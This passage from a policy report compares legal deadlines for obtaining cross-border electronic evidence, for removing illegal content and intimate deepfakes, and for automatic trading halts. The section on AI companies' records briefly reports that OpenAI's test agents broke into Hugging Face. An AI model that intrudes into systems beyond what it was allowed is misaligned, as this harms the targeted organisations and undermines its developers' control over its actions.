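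In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States for electronic evidence took about ten months on average, and some much longer. In 2014 a committee of states party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime said requests usually took six months to two years, and the UK government gave the same range in 2019. These are rough estimates, not counts of completed cases.

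Sending requests faster can save only some of this time, because each request still has to wait for a lawyer to review it. A newer European treaty, in the text published by the UK government (2026), lets states send requests electronically, though each state can set conditions for accepting them.

### Deadlines between states

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 2004, had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). Each party must run a contact point in a 24/7 network, which an investigator can use to have another state preserve data for at least 60 days. The investigator's country must send its formal request for the data within the preservation period or risk losing evidence for its own case, so the deadline needs no penalty.

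The convention's Second Additional Protocol would add deadlines for a state that receives a request for subscriber information, such as the name behind an account, or traffic data, which show who communicated with whom and when. The receiving state would have to make reasonable efforts to serve an order on the company within 45 days. It would then give the company up to 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 days to produce traffic data. If both kept to these limits, the company would produce subscriber information within 65 days and traffic data within 90.

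The first 45 days begin only when the receiving state has all the information it requires. Hungary and Costa Rica, which ratified the protocol in 2026, have declared that they need additional supporting information, which will vary from case to case (Dutch Treaty Database, *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*). The receiving state can therefore postpone the deadline by finding a request incomplete.

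Investigators could also send an order for subscriber information directly to a company. If the company refused, or did not answer within 30 days or a longer period stated in the order, investigators could enforce the order only through the company's government.

The protocol has two faster routes for emergencies, which it defines as situations that pose a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. An investigator could request stored data through the 24/7 network without a formal mutual assistance request. A government could also send an emergency mutual assistance request, which the other state must be ready to receive at any hour. Both routes require rapid action, but neither sets a deadline in hours.

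The protocol needs five ratifications and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. In August 2026 the Council of Europe counted four ratifications among 52 signatories, so the protocol was almost certainly not in force at the start of December.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is much further from taking effect. By early December, 96 countries had signed it, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States has not signed.

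The UN convention would create its own 24/7 network, but it doesn't set a number of days for answering a mutual assistance request. A state must act as soon as possible and take account of any deadline the requesting state suggests. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records a declaration by Vietnam that makes implementation subject to Vietnamese law, cooperation agreements and reciprocity. A suggested deadline may therefore have little force even between states that have ratified the convention.

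### Orders sent directly to companies

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States make agreements that allow each country's investigators to send orders directly to the other's companies. An agreement with the UK took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in 2024. The UK agreement lifts the legal barriers to disclosure but sets no common deadline for companies, so the deadline depends on the law of the country issuing the order. A British court order for stored data gives companies seven days to comply unless the judge sets a different period.

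The EU's e-Evidence Regulation sets common deadlines. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a company's representative in another to produce data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Article 10 sets both limits (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Authorities can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark. It covers only data that already exist when the order is issued, as Bird & Bird notes, so authorities cannot use it to order a wiretap.

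A company based outside the EU also has to comply if it offers services in the EU, even if it has no subsidiary or servers there (Clifford Chance, 2026). A companion directive requires providers to appoint a representative or designate an establishment in at least one member state to receive orders, and to give it the authority and resources to comply (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026).

| Instrument | Who must act | Time limit | If the party is late | Status in December 2026 |
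|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual legal assistance | Foreign state | Usually none | Diplomatic complaint | In force under many treaties |
| Budapest Convention, 24/7 network | Foreign state | No fixed number of hours | Diplomatic complaint | In force |
| Second Additional Protocol, orders sent through a state | Foreign state, then company | 45 days to serve the order, then 20 or 45 to produce data | No fine for the state | Four of five ratifications by August |
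| UK–US agreement | Company | Set by the issuing country | Depends on the issuing country's law | In force since October 2022 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Company | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Fine of up to 2% of worldwide turnover | Applicable since August; some national laws missing |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Foreign state | As soon as possible | Diplomatic complaint | Three of 40 ratifications |

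### Deadlines on states and on companies

Most of the time saved between ten months and the EU's 10-day limit comes from the direct route, which usually lets an investigator skip the queue at a foreign ministry and the application to a foreign court. In the Brazilian example, the company acts only in step 5. If the other steps stayed the same, a ten-day limit for the company would still leave the prosecutor waiting for most of the ten months.

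The threat of a fine still matters, because a company might otherwise leave foreign orders unanswered. The maximum fine is 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be €200 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A state that answers late risks little more than a complaint, or a late answer when it next needs help.

Under the European Investigation Order, which most EU member states use to obtain evidence from one another, the receiving state has 30 days to accept an order and normally another 90 to carry it out. It faces no automatic penalty for being late in a particular case. The new regulation cuts the limit from 120 days to 10 and shifts the duty to service providers, which can be fined.

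Member states were also late preparing to apply the new deadlines to companies. They had until 18 February 2026 to put the companion directive into national law. Portugal published its law on 20 August, two days after the orders became available, and gave providers six months to appoint a contact, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* expected part of the Dutch legislation only in early 2027. Companies must answer orders in the meantime, but each state has to set its own penalties, so in some states there may not yet be a fine for missing a deadline. The European Commission can take late states to court, but this usually takes years.

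Fines work less well when another country's law forbids a company to comply. An American provider could receive a European order for messages that US law bars it from disclosing. The provider can object within ten days, and a court in the issuing country may then have to decide whether the order stands. The provider does not hand over the data during that dispute, so the deadline may have little effect when the laws really conflict.

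An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove much of this conflict. Lawfare described the negotiations over it, and similar ones with Canada, as lengthy. The CLOUD Act is also controversial in Europe because it lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. In a memo of 23 November 2026, which Reuters obtained and EconoTimes summarised, the State Department told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the law and to raise the matter by 19 December.

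### What the direct routes have produced

British investigators have used the UK–US agreement heavily, but mostly for wiretaps, which mutual legal assistance could never provide. The best account is *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado 2025), which analyses a Justice Department report to Congress. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the UK sent 20,142 requests to American companies, about 27 a day. Of these, 20,105 were issued under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act and were mostly wiretap orders. Only 37 were court orders for stored data.

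The agreement did little to shorten the queue of mutual legal assistance requests that had helped justify it. Mutual legal assistance cannot be used to obtain a wiretap, so at most 37 requests under the agreement could have replaced a mutual assistance request. The UK continued to send mutual assistance requests at the same rate. Salgado recommends that countries with an agreement try requesting data directly first, and turn to mutual assistance only if the direct route fails or would clearly be futile.

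According to British figures in the report, the agreement contributed directly to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of drugs in the first half of 2024. It also helped identify 41 threats to life. These results suggest the data were valuable, but the report does not give the share of requests that produced anything useful. It is also unclear from the figures how many of the arrests depended on speed, because most of the requests had no slower equivalent.

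The United States sent only 63 requests to British companies over the same two years, all but one for stored data. Britain has few internet companies with users around the world. Although they were permitted to disclose data, some British providers hesitated to cooperate and did not answer promptly because they feared liability under UK data protection law. The Justice Department complained that the British government had done little to reassure them.

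Under the EU's newer system, authorities had begun issuing orders by 25 September, while some member states were still adopting their laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). In February, before the regulation applied, the EU's criminal justice agency, Eurojust, identified difficulties with notifications, deadlines and differing national models, according to Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues*. The regulation has applied for less than four months, which is too short to judge whether getting evidence faster leads to more solved crimes.

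### The review that speed removes

Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because a second state reviews the request. Its officials can check whether the alleged act is a crime in their country, whether the case is political, and whether the request is too broad. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that European investigators can now compel a provider to hand over evidence without the other state's active cooperation.

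In *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata*, the Swedish writer Alexandersson (2026) objects that Swedish companies must now carry out foreign orders, sometimes concerning acts that are legal in Sweden and often without Swedish authorities being told. The regulation is based on the presumption that every member state respects the rule of law, which Alexandersson considers somewhat naive.

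The regulation keeps part of the old review for the most sensitive data. Orders for message contents and most traffic data need a judge's approval, and the suspected offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The issuing authority must normally notify the state where the company's representative is based. That state then has ten days to refuse on any of four grounds:

- a legal privilege, an immunity or press freedom protects the data;
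- in exceptional circumstances, the order would clearly breach a fundamental right;
- a court has already finally tried the person for the same acts;
- the act is not a crime in the notified state, unless it belongs to a list of serious offences.

These protections have large gaps. The issuing authority does not have to give notice when it requests subscriber data, or when it reasonably believes that both the offence and the person are in its own country. Suppose an anonymous user of a Swedish service insults the president of a member state where doing so is a crime. A prosecutor in that state could order the company to identify the user without notifying any Swedish official.

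Even when another state must be notified, the company must hand over the data if that state does not object within ten days. Under mutual legal assistance, an official can block a request by doing nothing. Treating silence as consent solves the enforcement problem, since a slow state can no longer hold up an investigation. But an overworked office may let bad orders through because nobody has read them.

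Ireland is likely to face the most of this pressure. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) reports that technology companies store and process a large amount of potentially relevant data there. If orders arrive faster than Irish officials can assess them, the right to refuse will have little practical value.

In an emergency, the company has eight hours to comply and the notified state has 96 hours to object, so the issuing authority may have the data for 88 hours before the objection period ends. If the notified state then objects, the authority must delete the data or restrict their use, but investigators will still know what they have read. This is easier to accept when someone's life is in danger, provided that authorities do not define emergencies too broadly.

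Companies can object too, for instance when an order contains an obvious error or appears to breach a journalist's legal protections. However, they may be fined for refusing, and the regulation generally protects them from liability to users if they comply in good faith. A company with only a few hours to decide therefore has a strong reason to hand over the data.

Other instruments protect rights differently. Under the UK–US agreement, an order must target a specific person, account or device, so neither country can use it to collect data in bulk (Covington, 2019). British orders also cannot target Americans or people in the United States. The Budapest protocol lets each state demand notice whenever a foreign authority writes directly to one of its companies, and both Hungary and Costa Rica have done so. Costa Rica may also require the company to consult the country's prosecutors before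 disclosing anything.

The UN convention allows a state to refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the requesting state is prosecuting someone for political opinions. Critics worry that governments may widen the convention's scope. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI and a Russian one that covers extremism. Treating silence as consent after ten days may be tolerable among EU members, which share a court and a charter of rights, but it would be dangerous in a treaty whose signatories include both democracies and governments that imprison their critics.

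### AI companies' records and incident reports

The e-Evidence Regulation covers some AI services more clearly than others. It applies to online services that let users communicate with one another, and to those that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud company that hosts a criminal's AI agent falls in the second group. A chatbot that saves conversations may too, though its provider could argue that storage is incidental to answering questions.

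The records of an AI company's internal tests are harder to obtain. An order must concern a service offered in the EU, and logs from an unreleased model probably do not. If an American developer's test agents broke into a European company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, European police might therefore need mutual legal assistance to get the logs. The deadline also could not start until investigators knew which developer to ask, and Hugging Face did not know this when it first disclosed the attack.

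Incident reports raise a different problem, because a government may already hold information that another country needs. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to learn of incidents reported to the European AI Office. They also point to obstacles in the United States, where some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

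Article 78(5) permits sharing but neither requires it nor sets a deadline. Inside the EU, by contrast, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A deadline for sharing outside the EU would be useful only if a confidentiality agreement were already in place. The UK and the United States signed their data agreement in October 2019, and it took effect three years later. Starting such negotiations after a model's weights had been stolen would be far too late.

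Two governments could adapt the EU's approach to silence for urgent AI incidents. They could agree in advance that a company's first notice to one government would go to the other's 24-hour contact point after a day unless the authority that received it objected. That way, an official could not block the warning merely by leaving it unread. The shared notice could leave out technical details, as early warnings under the Cyber Resilience Act can.

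## Deadlines for removing illegal content and intimate deepfakes

Platforms often get less time to delete a post than to hand over evidence, because every hour a post stays up lets more people see and copy it. Four well-known rules set deadlines ranging from one hour to 48 hours. Germany's 24-hour rule seems to have made online discussion less hateful and prevented some attacks. A test on X found that legal pressure got intimate deepfakes removed when the platform's own policy did not. But neither result isolates the effect of a short deadline, and short deadlines may also lead platforms to delete lawful posts.

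### Four removal deadlines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany, which could face penalties from January 2018. Anyone could report a post. The platform then had 24 hours from receiving the complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" content, and usually seven days if the case was less clear. The law defined unlawful content by reference to about 20 existing criminal offences, including insult and incitement to hatred. Germany repealed most of the law in May 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act replaced it. The EU act requires timely decisions on complaints but does not specify a number of hours.

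The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, sets the shortest limit. A public authority in any member state can order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. The authority must normally explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending that platform its first order.

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including those made with AI. Its duties for platforms began on 19 May 2026. The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that its publication was not consensual and gives contact details. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN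 Act Compliance*, platforms must also tell users clearly how to make a request.

In February 2026, India cut its limit for removing content from 36 hours to three, counted from a court order or a written government notice that the content is unlawful. It also cut the limit for complaints from individuals about nude or sexual images of themselves, including AI-made ones, from 24 hours to two.

| Rule | Who can trigger it | Clock start and limit | Maximum penalty |
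|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG, mostly repealed in 2024 | Anyone | 24 hours from the complaint if manifestly unlawful, otherwise usually 7 days | €50 million |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Public authority | 1 hour from the order | 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failure |
| Take It Down Act | Person shown, or a representative | 48 hours from a valid request | $53,088 per violation |
| India's 2026 rules | Court or government; person shown, for intimate images | 3 hours from the order or notice; 2 hours from a complaint about intimate images | Loss of safe harbour |

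In all four cases the deadline runs from when the platform receives a complaint, request or order. *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, suggests that platforms give each request a confirmation number. That would also help a victim prove when the 48 hours began.

The length of a deadline is a poor guide to how hard it is to meet, because the rules differ on who decides whether a post is illegal. Under the EU's one-hour rule, an authority has already made that decision, and the platform only has to find and delete the post. Under NetzDG, platform staff had to assess complaints under German criminal law themselves, and under the Take It Down Act they have to judge whether a request is valid.

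When an authority decides what is illegal, the risk of error moves to the state. The EU regulation lets the platform's home country review a foreign order within 72 hours and cancel the order's effect if it seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. In India, the government can decide that a post is unlawful and demand its removal without going to court. X challenged the online portal that officials use for such demands, but an Indian court dismissed the case in September 2025. Platforms have three hours to comply, which leaves little time to contest a notice that targets a critic of the government.

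### What NetzDG changed

NetzDG required platforms to publish figures on complaints every six months. In the first half of 2018, users reported about 215,000 items on YouTube and 265,000 on Twitter. YouTube removed 27 per cent of the items reported to it and Twitter acted on 11 per cent, both mostly within 24 hours. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items. In 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete figures, partly because its NetzDG complaint form was hard to find.

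Platforms rejected most complaints, so these figures don't suggest that they deleted whatever anyone reported. The figures also don't show how many removals were correct. The German government's September 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge this, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) provide better evidence on hate speech itself in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*. They collected tweets containing the word "refugee", scored each tweet's toxicity with a Google program, and compared users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with other users. After penalties began, toxicity fell by 19 per cent among the quarter of users who had been most toxic, and by about 5 per cent among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The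 data contain only tweets that were still online, so part of the fall reflects deletion and part may reflect users restraining what they posted.

The study then looked at attacks on refugees. Towns where the AfD had more Facebook followers per head should have gained more from the law, because more of their residents had been seeing hateful posts. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation in followers per head. Towns with many followers and towns with few had shown similar trends before the law, which makes other explanations less likely.

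A second method compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries, chosen from 21 to match Germany's hate crime record before the law. This comparison suggests that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year, or 3 per cent of the roughly 8,000 that German police recorded in 2018. The local effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and attitudes to refugees did not improve. The most likely explanation is that the law made it harder to organise attacks online.

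These results are valuable because few studies of response deadlines measure harm in the physical world. But they reflect the effect of the whole law, including its fines, complaint forms and public reports, not just the deadline. A seven-day limit with the same fines might have achieved as much, or attackers might have used the extra days to organise.

### The test on X

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives the clearest evidence that a legal duty affects removal. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude images of five fictional women and posted them 50 times from ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts as copyright violations and the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

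X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, but removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the other five.

The test involved fewer than 50 independent decisions because X handled the copies of each image in batches. The posts also averaged only about eight views, and the copyright reports had to include a longer legal statement. But these limits don't easily explain why 25 posts were removed under one reporting route and none under the other.

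The successful reports relied on copyright law, which sets no deadline in hours but requires platforms to act "expeditiously" on a valid notice to keep their protection from liability. Reports backed by this open standard and the threat of liability worked within a day, while reports under a policy that X could ignore without penalty achieved nothing. This supports giving victims an enforceable right to removal but leaves open how many hours the law should allow.

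Copyright is a poor substitute for such a right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Law of One's Own* that Congress designed it for copyright holders. A victim usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself, and X passes the name and address in her report to the person who posted the picture. In a preliminary test by Li and colleagues, X removed the image they reported but left identical copies online. The text of the Take It Down Act addresses each of these problems, though the Act may not solve them in practice.

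### Enforcement of the Take It Down Act

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. In the week before enforcement began, Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times for its article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. The checks tested whether a victim could make a request, which is easier to establish than whether the platform would remove the image on time.

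The FTC's first enforcement step also concerned missing forms. In May it sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, saying they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. The FTC did not formally find a violation but urged each company to comply immediately or risk a fine. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) notes that the FTC did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether they complied.

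The FTC doesn't appear to have fined any platform yet for missing the 48-hour limit. In late September, it was still asking victims to report platforms that had not responded in time (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Prosecutors have taken the harsher measures, against people who publish the images. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, reports that federal authorities seized two websites in the first such action under the Act. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, describes a 15-year prison sentence for James Strahler, who had threatened many victims and made sexual images of them, some with AI. These cases may deter others, but they don't show whether the 48-hour limit works.

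Earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt the law as a whole. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on three forums around the time Congress passed the Act and MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for intimate deepfakes, shut down. Sharing did not fall, and some of it seems to have moved to other sites. However, the Act did not require platforms to remove anything until a year later.

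The duty also does little for victims who don't know where their images are. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Qiwei Li, who led the X experiment, says that survivors still have to search for the images, document them, file reports and start again when a copy appears elsewhere. Platforms could take over some of this work by hashing, which means computing a digital fingerprint of an image and blocking later uploads that match it. The FTC recommends this, according to the National Law Review. But small edits to an image can prevent a match, and the Act doesn't require platforms to remove copies that aren't identical.

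### The incentive to delete lawful posts

Li also warned Hindi that a law requiring fast removal "risks creating collateral damage". The objection is that a platform can be fined for leaving an illegal post up but loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful one. France's Constitutional Council accepted this argument in 2020, when it struck down a 24-hour rule for hateful posts and a one-hour rule for terrorist content and child abuse images. Similar incentives produce over-reporting of data breaches, but that mainly wastes officials' time rather than silencing people.

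Suppose a lawful post is worth $1 to a platform, and keeping an illegal one brings a fine of $53,088. If the platform thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a reported post is illegal, keeping it costs $531 on average and deleting it costs 99 cents. The platform will delete it, and under time pressure it won't pay anyone to look more closely.

If the regulator instead fined only one in 1,000 such failures, keeping the same post would cost about 53 cents on average, and the platform would leave it up. NetzDG worked more like this, because German regulators reserved fines for systematic failures, which may explain why platforms rejected so many complaints. The Take It Down Act allows a fine for each violation, so its effect will depend on how often the FTC imposes one.

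Studies confirm that platforms remove lawful material, but not that short deadlines cause these removals. In 2004 a Dutch digital rights group posted a text by a long-dead author with ten internet providers and sent each a false copyright complaint, and seven removed the text. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample from more than 100 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 per cent targeted the wrong work, and another 28 per cent raised serious questions about their validity. Neither the Dutch complaints nor the requests in the 2016 study were subject to a deadline fixed in hours.

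In a 2024 study, The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, tracked comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages. It judged about 99 per cent of those in Germany to be lawful, but the figure includes comments that page owners removed and comments that broke a platform's own rules. The share was almost as high in Sweden, at about 95 per cent, although Sweden had no equivalent of Germany's NetzDG. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary moderation than about the German deadline.

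Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that Germans withdrew from controversial subjects after NetzDG, and use of the affected platforms rose by 8.1 per cent relative to comparable platforms and countries. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, two of the researchers, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, conclude that moderation can reduce hate without harming public debate. The original study is more cautious because lost speech is difficult to measure. A person whose lawful post is removed may stop writing about the subject.

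### How quickly the harm spreads

Risking some wrong removals is easiest to justify when copies spread fast. After a gunman livestreamed an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, so even a 24-hour deadline would have been far too slow.

Attention to most posts also fades quickly. The paper on the X experiment cites research showing that interest in online content peaks within 30 hours. If views per hour halve every 12 hours, the share of views still to come *t* hours after posting is 2^(−*t*/12). The table applies this invented rate to a platform that removes an image exactly at its deadline.

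| Limit | Views prevented if the victim reports at once | Views prevented if she reports a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 21% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 6% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 2% |

On these assumptions, the 48-hour limit prevents very little of the early viewing. A three-hour limit prevents much more, but mainly for victims who find the image immediately, because most of the early viewing has already happened by the time someone finds it a day later.

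Views are an incomplete measure of harm, though. An intimate image that stays online for years can turn up whenever an employer or a new acquaintance searches for the victim's name. For that harm, getting the image removed at all matters much more than whether removal takes three hours or 48. The 48-hour limit is easier to defend for an old image than for one that is spreading now, but the Take It Down Act applies it to both.

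### Reducing the number of wrong removals

A narrow category of content makes fast decisions easier. NetzDG covered insult, and whether a post is an insult can depend on irony or an earlier quarrel. The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, which a reviewer can usually recognise at a glance. But the image doesn't show whether the person consented. The removal duty also has no exception for matters of public concern, although the Act's criminal part does. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear and narrow rules based on existing law. They also suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, although many users would object to a platform rewriting their words.

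A counter-notice lets the person who posted something contest its removal. Under US copyright law, the platform must normally restore the material 10 to 14 business days after a valid counter-notice, unless the complainant sues. This gives the platform a reason to consider both sides, but a political post may be restored only after the election it concerns. The same rule could be disastrous for victims of intimate image abuse, because an abuser could send a false counter-notice and force the victim to go to court. In 2021, NetzDG added a milder version that let users ask the platform to reconsider. The Take It Down Act requires neither procedure, and it protects platforms from liability when they delete lawful images in good faith.

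Penalties for false notices deter some bad requests before they reach a reviewer. US copyright law already allows claims against people who knowingly misrepresent an infringement, but proving what someone knew is expensive and few people sue. The proposed NO FAKES Act of 2026, which covers unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, would combine counter-notices with penalties for false notices and false counter-notices, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). For intimate images, any penalty should apply only to deliberate lies. A victim who mistakes one picture for another does not deserve a fine, and fear of being fined could keep others from reporting.

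None of these measures makes it expensive for the platform itself to delete a lawful post. If a law fined a platform *F* for keeping an illegal post and *W* for deleting a lawful one, and each mistake was equally likely to be fined, the platform would save money by deleting any post whose chance of being illegal exceeded *W*/(*F* + *W*). With *F* at $53,088 and *W* at $5,000, that threshold is about 9 per cent, compared with almost zero when *W* is $1. But a high *W* would make platforms hesitate over real victims' requests, which is the problem the law set out to solve.

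For intimate images, it may be better to make mistakes easy to reverse by hiding a reported image within a few hours, then taking several days to decide whether to delete it. A human reviewer could hear from the person who posted the image without revealing the victim's address. The EU's terrorist content regulation already makes some reversals possible by requiring platforms to keep removed material for six months. Hiding posts first would work less well for political speech, because anyone could silence an opponent for several days with a false complaint. A short deadline for removing political speech is safer when it starts with an order from a court or an independent authority.

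## Automatic trading halts where harm outruns human response

Even a one-hour deadline, like the EU's for removing terrorist content, would be far too long for a stock market, where faulty software can lose millions of dollars a minute. Exchanges and regulators therefore decide on a response in advance, and a measurement, such as a 7 per cent fall in prices, triggers it. US trading halts have worked fairly well after decades of adjustment, but China withdrew its version within a week. For AI, the most promising part of this approach is limiting in advance what a system may do. Automatic shutdowns are harder to transfer, because misbehaviour is much harder to measure than a price.

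### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

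By 2:45 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent. The market-wide circuit breaker did not stop trading, because it required a fall of 10 per cent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have triggered it.

A smaller automatic control did work. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market detected such a chain and stopped matching orders for five seconds. The price had dropped 12.75 points in the half second before the pause, and it rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*).

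Duffy chaired the exchange's parent company and had an interest in praising its systems. But the regulators' report also describes prices steadying after the pause. Many individual shares, which had no such control, kept falling for minutes, and a few traded at one cent. That afternoon the exchanges agreed to cancel trades priced at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 p.m. price. The cancellations affected 286 securities, according to the SEC.

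### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a missed software update nearly ruined Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on.

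When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting rid of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

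Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open. The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

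The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. A one-hour reporting deadline starting at the opening bell would have expired at 10:30 a.m., about 15 minutes after the faulty trading ended.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the trading error (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). The fine was less than 3 per cent of what the error had cost the firm.

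### Deciding the response in advance

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent in a day the previous October. Regulators added price bands for individual shares after the Flash Crash. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

| Control | What it measures | Trigger | Automatic response |
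|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | 7%, 13% or 20% | 15-minute halt at 7% or 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later; closure for the day at 20% |
| Price band | A share's price against its average over the past five minutes | 5% either way for most large companies, wider for many others | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
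| Market access rule | Each order and the broker's total exposure | Limits that the broker sets | The broker's system blocks the order |

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes. The LULD Plan, according to its official site, bars trades more than 5 per cent above or below that average, so nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. A wave of selling then pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75. If buyers accept all the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

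The band also moves with the price. If the five-minute average falls to $24.60, the new limits are $23.37 and $25.83. A share can therefore lose a fifth of its value over an afternoon without a pause, provided it falls slowly enough. The band is meant to stop sudden errors and gaps in trading while letting prices respond to bad news.

In all three controls, people make the difficult decision beforehand, when they choose the threshold. Reports come too late to stop a crash, but they help regulators set better thresholds. Under a later SEC rule, Regulation SCI, an exchange with a serious system failure must notify the SEC immediately and send a written notice within 24 hours. The joint report on the Flash Crash took almost five months.

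Firms can also treat a duty to install automatic controls as a paperwork exercise. The market access rule already applied to Knight in 2012. The firm's compliance review had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself failed. The chief executive had to certify each year that the controls complied with the rule, but instead signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could fail in a similar way.

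### How well the halts have worked

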